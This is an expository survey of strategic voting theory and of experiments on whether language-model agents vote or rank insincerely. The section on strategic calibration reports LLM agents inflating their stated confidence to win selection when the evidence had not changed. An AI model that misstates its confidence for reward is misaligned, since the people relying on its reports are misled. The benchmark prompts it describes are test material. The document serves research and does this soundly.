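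Now suppose everyone expects any close race to be between Orange and Blue. Green's supporters then expect a vote for Green to have no effect, so they switch to Orange. Orange beats Blue by 8 to 6 and Green gets no votes, which again confirms the expectation. By the same reasoning, Green wins if everyone expects any close race to be between Green and Blue.

A modest change in beliefs can move the electorate from one equilibrium to another. If q is the chance that Orange rather than Green is in the close race with Blue, Green supporters switch to Orange when 0.90q exceeds 1.30(1 − q), that is, when q is above 59%. A poll that raised everyone's estimate of q from 50% to 60% would change the winner from Blue to Orange without changing anyone's preferences.

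Forsythe and colleagues ran 288 elections using plurality, Borda and approval voting (in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like). By the end of a series of elections, most votes fitted a single equilibrium, but that equilibrium varied between groups and voting rules. Plurality usually produced a two-candidate race, while Borda and approval voting often produced close three-way races. Blue won some elections under each rule, both with and without polls.

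In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993) studied what helps a divided majority unite under plurality voting. Pre-election polls significantly reduced how often the minority's candidate won. The winner was usually whichever of the majority's two candidates was listed first on the poll and the ballot, an arbitrary detail that gave voters something to coordinate on. Groups also learned to coordinate from the results of their previous elections.

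Real voters may coordinate less completely than the voters in these equilibria. Myatt (2007) predicts that only some supporters of the weaker challenger will abandon it, and that the number depends partly on how precise their information is.

### Voting one after another

If voters vote in turn and see the earlier ballots, one can solve the election by backward induction. The last voter's best ballot is easy to find for every possible set of earlier ballots. The second-to-last voter can then predict the last voter's response, and so on back to the first. This usually determines which result to expect, but Xia and Conitzer found that the result can be paradoxical.

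Suppose five voters vote one after another under plurality rule and know one another's preferences. Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates a-b-c, voter 3 ranks them b-c-a, and voters 4 and 5 rank them c-a-b. By backward induction, b wins, although four of the five voters prefer a to b.

Candidate a cannot win, because if voter 3 votes for c, voters 4 and 5 can complete a majority for c, their favourite. Voter 3 will therefore get either c or b, the only candidate it prefers to c. Candidate c cannot win either, because if voters 1 and 2 both vote for b, voter 3 will complete a majority for b, its favourite. Voters 1 and 2 can therefore avoid c, which they like least, and so b wins.

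The argument also works with 50 voters like the first two, one like the third and 50 like the last two. Candidate b then wins even though 100 of the 101 voters prefer a. People are unlikely to reason through 101 turns, but a computer can almost instantly work through the 176,851 running totals possible with three candidates and 100 voters. The paradox is therefore more likely in a vote among programs that know one another's preferences than in a vote among people.

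Primaries also divide an election into stages. In Colorado in 2022, thousands of Democrats reportedly changed their registration to vote against Lauren Boebert in the Republican primary, but she won. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov, 2026) studies a model in which parties hold plurality primaries and the nominees then compete in a general election.

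An election with strategic voters may have no equilibrium in which voters choose their ballots without randomizing. In an example from Cleveland and colleagues, two parties choose nominees at the same time, and one strategic voter in each party decides between two candidates. Given the other voters' preferences, whichever party is losing could win by switching its nominee, so no pair of nominees is stable.

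When primaries are held one after another, the usual concept is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no voter could gain by departing from its plan at any stage, even after results that the plans would never produce. Cleveland and colleagues state that if there is no limit on the number of primaries, deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

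Their proof reuses the contest between two parties' nominees, which lacks an equilibrium only if the two nominees are chosen simultaneously, but it does not specify when they are chosen. The timing matters because if one decisive voter acted at each stage and saw all earlier results, backward induction would always find an equilibrium.

A companion theorem, which avoids this difficulty, shows that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a voter can guarantee a given result whatever its opponents do. As in the proof for second-order Copeland, the voter has to solve a logic problem, but here an opponent controls some of the choices.

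Cleveland and colleagues suggest that this hardness could protect elections from some strategic behaviour, but they acknowledge that real elections may have too few parties and stages for it to matter. With two parties of ten candidates each, a voter who may vote in both primaries has only 121 combinations of ballots to try, including abstentions.

### Voters who share a goal but hold different evidence

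Members of a jury or a board may want the same result and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Even with two options, they may have a reason to vote against their own evidence. A vote changes the result only when the others are evenly split, and such a split is itself evidence.

*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vote on strict COVID rules, which everyone wants only if the virus is high-risk. Each voter receives a private signal, which reads "high" with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low. Suppose high and low risk are equally likely beforehand, and ten other voters follow their signals. A 5–5 split among them would be very unlikely if the risk were high. A voter who assumes such a split should therefore put the chance of high risk below 2%, even after receiving a "high" signal, and vote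 against the rules.

The problem is more serious when a decision requires unanimity. Suppose each of twelve jurors has independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the jurors consider wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. A juror with evidence of innocence can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote guilty. If those eleven are voting according to their evidence, the odds of guilt are about a million to one, so this juror should vote guilty too. But if everyone ignored evidence of innocence, guilty votes would provide no evidence of guilt. In the symmetric equilibrium, jurors with evidence of guilt always vote guilty, and those with evidence of innocence vote guilty about 81% of the time.

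| Votes needed to convict | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | all follow their evidence | about 4 in a billion | 93% |
| 12 of 12 | strategically | 14% | 37% |
| 7 of 12 | all follow their evidence, which is an equilibrium | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Enlarging the jury does not solve the problem. In this example, the share of innocent defendants convicted under unanimity approaches 16% as the number of jurors grows. According to Han and colleagues, Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that strategic voters have an equilibrium that almost always reaches the right decision in a large group under any rule short of unanimity, but that under unanimity the probability of a mistake does not disappear. The unanimity rule is the main cause of the problem, because strategic jurors make fewer mistakes overall than jurors who follow their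 evidence under the same rule, even though they convict far more innocent people.

Han and colleagues extended this research to groups that can coordinate and whose members may have different goals. Some voters always prefer to accept a proposal, some always prefer to reject it, and others want to accept it only in one state of the world. The informed majority decision is the one that would win if everyone knew the true state.

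In one of their examples, a proposal needs 60% of the vote. 20% of voters always support it, 30% always oppose it, and the remaining half want it only if the risk is high. Each of them receives a "high" signal with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. If they follow their signals, expected support is exactly 60% when the risk is high, so the result in a large electorate is close to a coin toss. If they also vote to accept a quarter of the time after a "low" signal, expected support is 62.5% when the risk is high and 55% when it is low, so a large electorate will almost always decide correctly.

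Han and colleagues proved that groups able to coordinate will correct such biases. They consider sets of strategies from which no group could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating together. At least one such set always exists. As the electorate grows and this tolerance shrinks to zero, all such sets lead to the informed majority decision with probability approaching one. This result is stronger than showing that a good equilibrium exists, because it also means voters cannot get stuck in a bad one.

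The theorem covers votes between two options in which neither fixed camp can decide the result alone. Voters know the size of each camp and how reliable the signals are, and they plan their strategies before receiving any signals. Their signals must also be independent given the true state. This is doubtful for a panel of agents built on the same language model, since they may all misread the evidence in the same way.

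### How software could change the choice of equilibrium

Universal strategic voting might therefore improve elections. When voters can form any coalition, they elect the Condorcet winner under plurality if one exists, and voters with different evidence can correct a biased rule if they coordinate. If everyone had equally good software, tactical skill would also no longer give some voters more influence than others.

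*One Person Many Votes* (2008) is more pessimistic about elections in which a divided majority faces a united minority. It describes two recurring problems: bad equilibria, which elect the minority's candidate, and multiple equilibria, which make it possible to change the result by manipulating voters' expectations. The experiments with Orange, Green and Blue support this view for voters who cannot make agreements. Majority voters could not have worked out whether to unite behind Orange or Green by calculating better, because the two candidates' positions were identical.

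Software could solve this problem with a shared convention. If all the majority's agents ran a program that backed Orange or Green, whichever came first on the ballot, Blue would never win, but the program's author would be choosing between the two for eight voters. If half of these voters used a rival program with the opposite convention, the majority would split 4–4 and Blue would win. Even when all voters are equally skilled, influence may therefore be unequal, because whoever writes the software or publishes the forecast it relies on may decide which equilibrium the voters reach.

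Shared forecasts could also make coordination more complete than Myatt predicts for voters with imprecise information. This would help a divided majority but make a false forecast more damaging, because a thousand copies of the same program would all desert the same candidate, whereas people respond to a misleading poll to different degrees and some of their errors may cancel out.

An agent trained to be honest might behave like a truth-biased voter, which would remove the worst equilibria. But if it refused to misstate its preferences even when its vote mattered, it would help Blue win in the three-candidate example.

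Researchers are also making it easier to compute equilibria from information that people can readily give. In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) define an equilibrium for players who can rank their own actions for each combination of the other players' actions, but cannot assign numerical utilities to the results. They provide learning rules for finding these equilibria, although they do not expect any method to be fast in every case. An agent could therefore work from its user's rankings, but it would still need to know which equilibrium the other agents would play. One way to find out is for all the agents to announce provisional ballots and revise them until none wants to change.

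## Repeated revision of ballots by algorithmic voters

In iterative voting, voters can see one another's ballots and change their own until nobody wants to change again. The final ballots decide the winner. People vote this way when they pick a meeting time on the website Doodle. *Itero* describes a web platform that holds a series of plurality votes, publishes the scores after each round, and ends when the ballots stop changing or the rounds run out.

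Iterative voting suits software better than people. Most people check a poll only a few times, but a program can revise its ballot thousands of times with little computation. It also doesn't need to forecast the other votes, because it can see them, and under plurality it can find its best reply by trying each candidate. Since every voter gets the same chance to manipulate, Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues (2013), in *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting*, want manipulation to be easy to compute, whereas research on computational hardness aimed to make it difficult.

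### Why the order of revision matters

Suppose three agents vote under plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. Agent 1 ranks the candidates a-c-b, agent 2 ranks them b-c-a, and agent 3 ranks them c-b-a. If all vote sincerely, each candidate gets one vote and candidate a wins the tie, which is the worst result for agents 2 and 3.

If agent 3 revises first, it switches to b, and b wins by two votes to one. Agent 1 cannot change this result, and if agent 3 returned to c, a would only win again, so the process stops. If agent 2 revises first, it switches to c, and c wins in the same way. The Condorcet winner is c, so the order of revision determines whether the agents elect it.

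Agents 2 and 3 both gain when either of them revises its ballot, but each would rather the other did, because the one that holds out longer gets its favourite. If both hold out until voting closes, *a* wins. Most of the theory leaves out this incentive to wait, because it assumes that voters look only one step ahead and take any improvement they can get.

Now suppose agents 2 and 3 revise simultaneously. Agent 2 switches to c and agent 3 to b, so each candidate still has one vote and a still wins. Each agent now sees that its favourite has one vote and would win with a second, so both switch back, and they repeat this forever. Copies of one program that check the ballots on the same schedule could easily fall into this cycle. They would escape it if each agent tossed a coin every round to decide whether to revise. In each round, there would be a 50% chance that exactly one agent revised,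 so the process would stop after two rounds on average.

### When revision is certain to stop

Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016), in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, extended a 2010 paper that began the formal study of this process. They proved that plurality voting always reaches a Nash equilibrium under four conditions:

- voters revise one at a time;
- all votes have equal weight;
- ties go to whichever candidate comes first in a fixed order;
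- a voter revises only to get a better winner, and votes for that winner.

With m candidates and n voters, the process takes at most m²n² revisions from any starting point, and at most mn if everyone starts with a sincere ballot.

The proof for a sincere start relies on the fact that only supporters of losing candidates ever revise. If one of them deserts x and makes y the winner, the previous winner keeps all its votes, so two candidates now have at least the old winning score. A later switch to x would only restore the losing score x had before, and it could take a vote from only one of the two leaders. So x can never win again, and nobody returns to it. Each voter can therefore desert each candidate at most once.

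The last of the four conditions is necessary. Suppose one voter always votes for a, while two agents rank the candidates a-b-c and c-b-a and currently vote for b and c. The alphabetical tie-break elects a. The second agent switches to b, which now wins. The first agent can make a win again by switching to either a or c, since both take a vote from b. If it switches to c, the second agent does too, and c wins. The first agent then returns to b, a wins again, and the cycle repeats. Meir and colleagues show that a voter who can improve the result can always get the same result by voting for the new winner, so a designer can require agents to vote this way without limiting the results they can achieve.

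Unequal weights can cause a cycle even when agents follow this rule and start with sincere ballots. In an example from Meir and colleagues, three agents with weights of 1, 2 and 3 rank the candidates c-d-b-a, b-c-a-d and a-b-c-d respectively. Other voters, who never revise, give one vote to b, two to c and three to d.

| Agent that revises | Ballots of the agents with weights 1, 2 and 3 | Totals for a, b, c, d | Winner |
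|---|---|---|---|
| (sincere start) | c, b, a | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a |
| weight 1 | d, b, a | 3, 3, 2, 4 | d |
| weight 2 | d, c, a | 3, 1, 4, 4 | c |
| weight 3 | d, c, b | 0, 4, 4, 4 | b |
| weight 1 | c, c, b | 0, 4, 5, 3 | c |
| weight 2 | c, b, b | 0, 6, 3, 3 | b |
| weight 3 | c, b, a | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a |

In 2012, Lev and Rosenschein, and independently Reyhani and Wilson, proved that the veto rule converges if voters revise their ballots one at a time and make their best reply. They also found that, among rules that give points for ballot positions, only plurality and veto are certain to converge. Koolyk and colleagues later found that revision starting from sincere ballots can cycle under instant runoff, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs. However, Meir and colleagues note that simulated voters almost always converge even under rules that allow cycles.

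### Restricted and cautious revisions

A designer who controls the agents' software can restrict how they revise their ballots. Grandi and colleagues studied two such restrictions. Under the first, a voter may only move its second choice to the top of its ballot, and only if the current winner is neither its first nor its second choice. Each voter can do this once, so with n voters the process stops after at most n revisions under any voting rule.

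Under the second restriction, a voter may raise only a candidate that its current ballot ranks above the winner, and only if this makes that candidate win. The current winner's position on the ballot does not change, so its score stays the same. The new winner must beat that score, or match it and win the tie-break. The winning score cannot rise forever, so the process must stop. This argument covers Copeland, maximin and all rules that give points for ballot positions. Grandi and colleagues had no proof of convergence for instant runoff, but it converged in all their experiments.

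Uncertainty about the count can also prevent cycles. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* assumes that a voter treats any totals close to the published ones as possible. Like the cautious manipulator described earlier, the voter revises only if the change might help and cannot backfire. Suppose the other voters' published totals are 40 for a, 38 for b and 25 for c, and a voter who prefers c to b and b to a thinks each total could be wrong by up to three votes. This voter switches to b, because c cannot win but a and b might be tied. A voter who trusted the totals would have no reason to switch. Plurality also converges when voters revise in this way.

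Cycles can return when a group decides several questions at once. *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (Kavner, Meir and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voters and two yes-or-no questions. Voter 3 never revises its ballot. Voter 1 has the deciding vote on the first question and wants its answer to differ from the current answer to the second. Voter 2 has the deciding vote on the second question and wants its answer to match the current answer to the first. Whatever the result, one of them changes its ballot, so the process never stops.

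In the simulations, such cycles were common when voters knew the exact totals and almost disappeared when voters were uncertain. More uncertainty made the ballots settle faster but reduced the improvement over the result of sincere voting. An organizer could therefore publish rounded scores to make a vote among programs settle, though the decision would be somewhat worse.

### When everyone revises at once

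The guarantees for revisions made one at a time do not carry over when all agents revise between published counts. Kloeckner (2022), in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, studied this case mainly for approval voting. His voters follow the Leader Rule, under which each approves every candidate it prefers to the current leader, and also the leader if it prefers the leader to the runner-up. If a Condorcet winner exists, every equilibrium of this process elects it, but Kloeckner constructed elections in which the voters cycle among other candidates and never reach an equilibrium.

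Such cycles were rare in his simulations when voters followed only the Leader Rule. When voters also refused to approve their least-liked candidates, cycles with bad results appeared in more than 15% of preference profiles in some settings. The cycles persist even if a small share of voters fails to revise each time. In a cycle, the number of polls before the election can determine who wins, and one rigged poll can prevent the Condorcet winner from being elected even if all later polls are accurate.

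Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs (2026), in *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting*, found that ballot revisions can cycle with only two voters, who rank the candidates a-b-c and b-a-c. Each voter's heuristic is to keep its favourite first and move the current winner to the bottom unless that winner is its favourite. The voting rule never elects a candidate if every ballot ranks the same rival higher, and if only one candidate is in the top two on every ballot, that candidate wins. Suppose a wins first. Voter 2 moves a to the bottom, so b wins. Voter 1 then moves b to the bottom, and c wins, although both voters like c least. Both voters then move c to the bottom, which restores the original ballots. With more candidates, the two voters elect every one of them in turn.

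Meir proved in 2015 that plurality voting converges even when any group of voters revises at once, if voters make only the cautious moves described above and the electorate is so large that no single vote matters. A committee of agents is too small for this result to apply, so it would be safer to let its members revise one at a time.

### Predicting whether a vote will settle

Software agents could also agree to revise their ballots as a coalition. Such revisions stop only at a strong equilibrium, which under plurality elects the Condorcet winner, but Goldberg and colleagues showed that voters may be unable to reach one. In their example, two voters rank the candidates a-b-c, and the other three rank them b-a-c, c-a-b and c-b-a. Ties go to the candidate latest in the alphabet. The Condorcet winner is a, and the ballots are stable only when everyone except the c-b-a voter votes for a.

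The b-a-c voter switches to a only when c is winning, and the c-a-b voter only when b is winning. Goldberg and colleagues proved that, starting from sincere ballots, no sequence of revisions ends with all four voters supporting a. These five voters would therefore keep revising forever.

It can also be hard to compute whether a vote will settle. Goldberg and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether coalitions starting from sincere ballots can reach a strong equilibrium within a given number of steps. In their proof, some voters switch to the Condorcet winner only after a candidate they like less has taken the lead. Each such candidate causes only three voters to switch, so settling quickly requires a small set of these candidates that together cause all the needed voters to switch. Finding that set is a known NP-complete problem.

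They proved a similar result for cycles of a given length when votes have weights, using the number-splitting problem PARTITION, as in the proof for the veto rule. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, three agents with these weights rank the candidates b-c-a, and a fourth agent, with weight 1, ranks them c-a-b. Fixed voters give 3 votes to a and 1 to b, and ties are alphabetical. All four agents start by voting for c:

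1. Agents with a total weight of exactly 3 switch to b, which ties with c at 4 and wins.
2. The fourth agent switches to a, which ties with b at 4 and wins.
3. All four agents prefer c to a, so those who left c return to it.

If the agents that switch to b have a total weight above 3, the fourth agent cannot overturn the result and voting stops. A cycle therefore exists exactly when the numbers can be split evenly.

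These hardness results, like those for manipulation, concern only the worst case. An organizer can also deal with cycles without predicting them. Checking whether the current ballots are stable is easy, even when coalitions may form. For each rival, the organizer counts the votes as if everyone who prefers that rival to the current winner had voted for it. The ballots are stable if none of these rivals would win. The organizer can also limit the number of rounds, but if the agents are still cycling at the last round, the winner depends on where the limit was set, and an agent that knows the limit in advance can time its last revision accordingly.

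### Whether revision improves the result

Even if voters eventually stop revising their ballots, they may be left with a poor winner. *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) measures this risk with the dynamic price of anarchy. This measure compares the winner under sincere voting with the worst winner that voters can reach by revising their sincere ballots, using both candidates' scores on the sincere ballots.

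By this measure, plurality does very well. The final winner is ranked first by at most one fewer voter than the sincere winner, because a candidate further behind never attracts new votes. Under veto, the ratio between the two winners' scores can grow with the number of candidates, and under Borda it can grow with the number of voters.

However, first places are a crude measure of how much voters like a candidate. In *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021), Kavner and Xia instead added up the utility that all voters get from the winner, based on where each ranks it. By this measure, the worst-case loss under plurality grows in proportion to the number of voters. Suppose 50 voters rank the candidates a-c-b, 50 rank them b-a-c and one ranks them c-b-a. If everyone votes sincerely, a wins on the tie-break. The last voter then switches to b, which wins by 51 to 50. If voters get 2 points of utility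 from their first choice and 1 from their second, total utility falls from 150 to 101.

Kavner and Xia also found that revision raises total utility on average when all rankings are equally likely. This happens because supporters of weaker candidates get to choose between the front-runners. Suppose four voters favour a, four favour b and three favour c. Two of the c supporters rank b second and one ranks a second. If everyone votes sincerely, a wins on the tie-break. One c supporter then switches to b, another responds by switching to a, and the third switches to b, which wins by 6 to 5. These switches produce the same result as a runoff between a and b, because they take account of second choices that a single plurality vote ignores.

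This average gain depends on how voters' preferences are distributed. In *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, Kavner and Xia (2024) studied large electorates in which each voter independently ranks the candidates a-b-c or b-c-a with probability p each, where p is between 1/3 and 1/2. The remaining probability is split equally between c-a-b and c-b-a. With an even number of voters, revision raises expected total utility if p is below 0.4 and lowers it if p is above 0.4. With an odd number, revision raises expected total utility throughout this range of p. In both cases the total change stays bounded as the electorate grows, so the average change per voter approaches zero.

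Grandi and colleagues tested their restricted revisions on 10,000 randomly generated profiles with five candidates and a Condorcet winner. Revision made voters more likely to elect the Condorcet winner under plurality and instant runoff, but not under Borda or veto. Instant runoff with the second restriction elected the Condorcet winner more than 95% of the time. All rankings were equally likely in these tests too, so the exact figures may not hold for real groups.

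Repeated revision can help only if some voter has a reason to change their ballot first. In the nine-voter example used earlier to compare voting rules, no voter has such a reason under plurality, so a wins even though b is the Condorcet winner. Meir and colleagues note that this lack of any reason to revise is usual with more than a handful of voters, and they consider their analysis most useful for small groups.

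### Agents that learn how to revise

In the models above, voters forget earlier rounds and do not plan ahead. *Learning Agents for Iterative Voting* (Airiau, Grandi and Perotto, 2017) instead studies agents that learn from experience. Each agent has private preferences and takes part in a series of plurality elections. Its reward depends on who wins each election, and it adjusts its voting strategy by reinforcement learning.

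*Learning agents for iterative voting* reports that, in extensive simulations, learning agents learned to make decisions comparable to those of well-known voting procedures. The decisions remained good as the number of agents or candidates grew. In *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, Liekah (2023) studied a similar setting where several agents learn independently and each receives a reward based on the previous winner.

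This is encouraging because the agents found good collective decisions while each pursued only its own reward. But learning by trial and error takes many elections, and a committee that votes once on a question cannot provide them. Its members' agents would have to learn in simulation, and could then meet opponents that behave differently from the simulated ones. An agent with a longer memory might also learn to hold out, as agents 2 and 3 would like to do in the opening example.

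Some experiments with language models involve one or two steps of repeated revision. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) shows a model the other voters' ballots and asks it for one ballot, which amounts to a single revision. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025), language-model agents vote twice on whether to hire a job candidate, each starting with only its own good or bad impression. In one example, an agent running the model DeepSeek R1 had a good impression of the candidate and switched its vote in the second round. This need not be manipulation, since the agents all want to hire only a qualified person and can learn something about the others' impressions from the first vote. Language models with conflicting preferences might settle on final ballots, cycle through the same ones, or refuse to change their votes, depending partly on whether they are willing to vote insincerely.

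## Whether language-model agents vote sincerely or strategically

The question of whether a language model votes strategically combines four others:

- Does it ever cast an insincere ballot?
- Does that ballot get it a better result?
- Is that the best result it could have got?
- Does it vote sincerely when an insincere ballot would gain it nothing?

An insincere ballot is not necessarily strategic, even in a tiny election. In the plurality example with three voters, voter 3 ranks the candidates c-b-a, one of the others votes for a and the other for b, and a wins ties. Voter 3 can submit six rankings. The two that put b first elect b, the best result voter 3 can get. The other four, including the sincere one, elect a. A model that submits c-a-b or a-b-c therefore misstates its preferences without changing the result. A model that votes sincerely may be honest, or may have overlooked the better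 ballot.

### The oracle benchmark

The benchmark in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* measures these things separately, using 600 elections with five voters and three, four or five candidates, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff or Copeland. The model plays one voter and receives its own ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break. A program called the oracle tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approved candidates, and records which ones improve the result. In exactly half of the elections, at least one ballot improves the result.

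The table defines the measures and gives the scores of three simple voters. The perfect manipulator casts its best ballot if it can gain by voting insincerely and votes sincerely otherwise, like the truth-biased voters in the research on equilibria.

| Measure | Elections counted | The voter | Always sincere | Random ballot | Perfect manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation discovery | manipulable | gets a better winner than by voting sincerely | 0% | 22.0% | 100% |
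| Optimal manipulation | manipulable | gets the best winner available | 0% | 20.8% | 100% |
| Near miss | manipulable | votes insincerely without improving the result | 0% | 70.8% | 0% |
| False manipulation | not manipulable | votes insincerely | 0% | 92.8% | 0% |
| Invalid ballot | all | gives no usable ballot | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports no results for language models, and as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published any. The baselines will help interpret such results. A random ballot improves the outcome for the voter in 22% of manipulable elections, so a model needs to do clearly better than that to show any skill. Random voting is still a bad strategy, because its losses almost cancel its gains. In manipulable elections it moves the winner up the voter's ranking by 0.05 places on average, compared with 1.26 for the perfect manipulator.

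Random ballots also succeed more often under some rules than others, from 13% under Borda to 30% under instant runoff. The benchmark's hypothesis is that models will find more manipulations under plurality than under instant runoff, but random ballots succeed slightly less often under plurality (27%). A fair comparison between rules would therefore measure how far a model exceeds the success rate of random ballots under each rule.

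The measure of false manipulation is too broad. Under plurality, the model submits a full ranking, but only first place counts. With five candidates, 23 of the 119 insincere rankings keep the favourite first and so cannot change the result, yet the benchmark scores them the same as rankings that put another candidate first. Under approval voting, the benchmark treats approving the top half of the candidates, rounded up, as the only sincere ballot. It therefore counts a voter who approves only its favourite as insincere, even though that voter has not approved any candidate over one it prefers.

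Each election comes with four prompts. The sincere prompt asks the model to vote according to its true preferences, and the strategic prompt asks it to use any valid ballot to get the winner it likes best. The civic prompt mentions that honest voting is important for collective decisions. The expert prompt describes the model as a specialist in voting theory and asks for the best achievable winner. Comparing results across the prompts can separate willingness to manipulate from skill at it, since a model that fails under the strategic prompt probably cannot find the manipulation. But every prompt pushes the model toward either sincere or strategic voting, so without a neutral prompt that only asks for a ballot, the benchmark cannot show how a model votes by default.

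The planned test also limits each response to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and asks only for the ballot, so the model has little room to work out the count. A low score would be weak evidence about how well an agent that can run code would do, since such an agent could try 120 ballots with a few lines of code.

### Misreporting in matching markets

The closest measurements come from matching, where applicants rank the places they want and a procedure assigns them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), five agents competed for five places, described as jobs, high schools or nursery schools. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. Each agent knew everyone's preferences and could submit a false ranking.

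Whether a false ranking helps depends on the procedure. Suppose applicants 1 and 3 both like place X best, and applicant 2 likes Y best. Applicant 1 has the highest priority at X, and applicant 3 has priority over applicant 2 at Y. The Boston mechanism first assigns places permanently to applicants who ranked them first, so applicant 1 gets X, applicant 2 gets Y, and applicant 3 gets whatever is left. Applicant 3 would have got Y by ranking it first. Under deferred acceptance, every assignment is provisional until the end, so applicant 3 can try X first and still displace applicant 2 from Y.

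A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, or EADA, identifies applicants who held a place temporarily, caused someone else to be rejected, and then lost the place. It cancels those applications and runs the procedure again. This can give applicants better places, but in some markets an applicant can gain by misreporting. The study also covered random serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a random order, and top trading cycles, in which they trade their priorities.

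| Mechanism | Strategyproof for applicants | Truthful rankings from language models | Truthful rankings from people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| EADA | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | yes | mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | no | by far the lowest of the five | widespread misreporting |

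The figures for deferred acceptance and EADA come from two sets of preferences that researchers had also tested on people, using the same instructions. The other comparisons with people are less closely matched.

The prompts differed only in how they explained the mechanism, yet the models nearly always ranked truthfully under deferred acceptance and often gave false rankings under the Boston mechanism, so a general habit of honesty cannot explain these results. The models seem to have responded to what a false ranking could gain them. They may also have recalled the theory, since some named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither. Such recall would also help them with well-known voting rules, because their training data probably includes plenty of advice on tactical voting.

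Misreporting usually helped agents under the Boston mechanism. Under EADA, few agents gained from misreporting and many ended up worse off, even when their preferences made a beneficial misreport possible. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether these agents had misunderstood the rules or had tried to be too clever. They also compared each agent's result with what it would have received if every agent had been truthful, so an agent's gain or loss may partly reflect other agents' false rankings. The oracle benchmark avoids this problem by holding the other ballots fixed.

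People make similar mistakes. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), misreporting preferences left 13% of participants under deferred acceptance and 27% under EADA with a worse place, and none with a better one.

### Incentives to exaggerate

Agents can also influence a group's decision by overstating how sure they are. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested this in a system that selects among agents by their reported confidence. The experimenters fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected, reported confidence was 0.218 higher than under a neutral request. Of the agents whose selection this could change, 95.8% crossed the cutoff.

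A payoff that also rewarded accuracy reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of these agents still crossed the cutoff. The evidence had not changed, so the agents were responding to the payoff. But exaggerating is much easier than manipulating an election, because the agent only has to name a higher number, without predicting anyone else's vote.

### Committee votes under instructions to win

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested three copies of a Qwen model, each representing a different group and explicitly instructed to get the best payoff for that group. One copy requested a plan, another chose the one plan that would go to a vote, and all three then voted. If any copy voted no, every group received a fallback payoff.

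All 37 plans that helped every group passed, and in all 83 cases where a plan would have hurt one group, that group's representative vetoed it. But a yes-or-no vote between a plan and a known fallback gives voters no reason to vote insincerely, so these votes show only that the model can identify which outcome is better for the group it represents. Ali had also selected the model through a screening test in which it rejected every losing offer.

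Choosing a plan was a harder strategic test because the proposer had to predict how the others would vote. In one game, the fallback was worth 41 points to the proposer's group. The proposer offered a plan that would have given its group 77 points but left another group nine points worse off, and that group's representative vetoed it. A different plan would have given the proposer's group 57 points and left both other groups better off than the fallback, so it would probably have passed.

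This mistake was typical. In 60 games, the proposer offered one of the two plans that helped everyone only six times, and only two of those offers were the plan that was better for its own group. When the display also showed how many groups would gain from each plan, these numbers rose to 31 and 14. A model that cannot reliably foresee a veto when it can see everyone's payoffs may also struggle to vote tactically, because that too depends on other people's votes. The benchmark's task is easier in this respect, because it shows the model the other ballots.

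### Applying a rule and noticing what is unknown

Current models can at least apply simple rules correctly. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended one of five options to two users who had rated all of them. When told to pick either the option with the highest total rating or the option whose lower rating of the two was highest, the models chose correctly in all 1,500 trials. A manipulator must also repeat the count for many possible ballots, and an instant-runoff count has several stages.

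The models disagreed when no rule was given. In artificial examples where the two rules favoured different options, GPT chose the option with the highest total 95.5% of the time, Qwen 59.2% and Claude 43.9%. Repeating the same prompt changed the chosen option in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Ballots might vary less, because a manipulable election has a single right answer and these questions did not. Even so, if a benchmark collects each ballot only once, researchers could mistake a chance answer for a settled tendency.

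A voter with incomplete information needs to do more than apply a rule correctly. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models on questions about ranked preferences, some of which had no determinable answer. The models did much worse on these, and in several settings almost never identified them as unanswerable. When comparing two sets of items, they usually picked the set containing the highest-ranked item as better, even if the other set had 20 items.

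The models also had to use a list of partial comparisons to decide whether one item ranked above another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer when the comparisons did not settle the question. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B often missed an answer that followed from the list.

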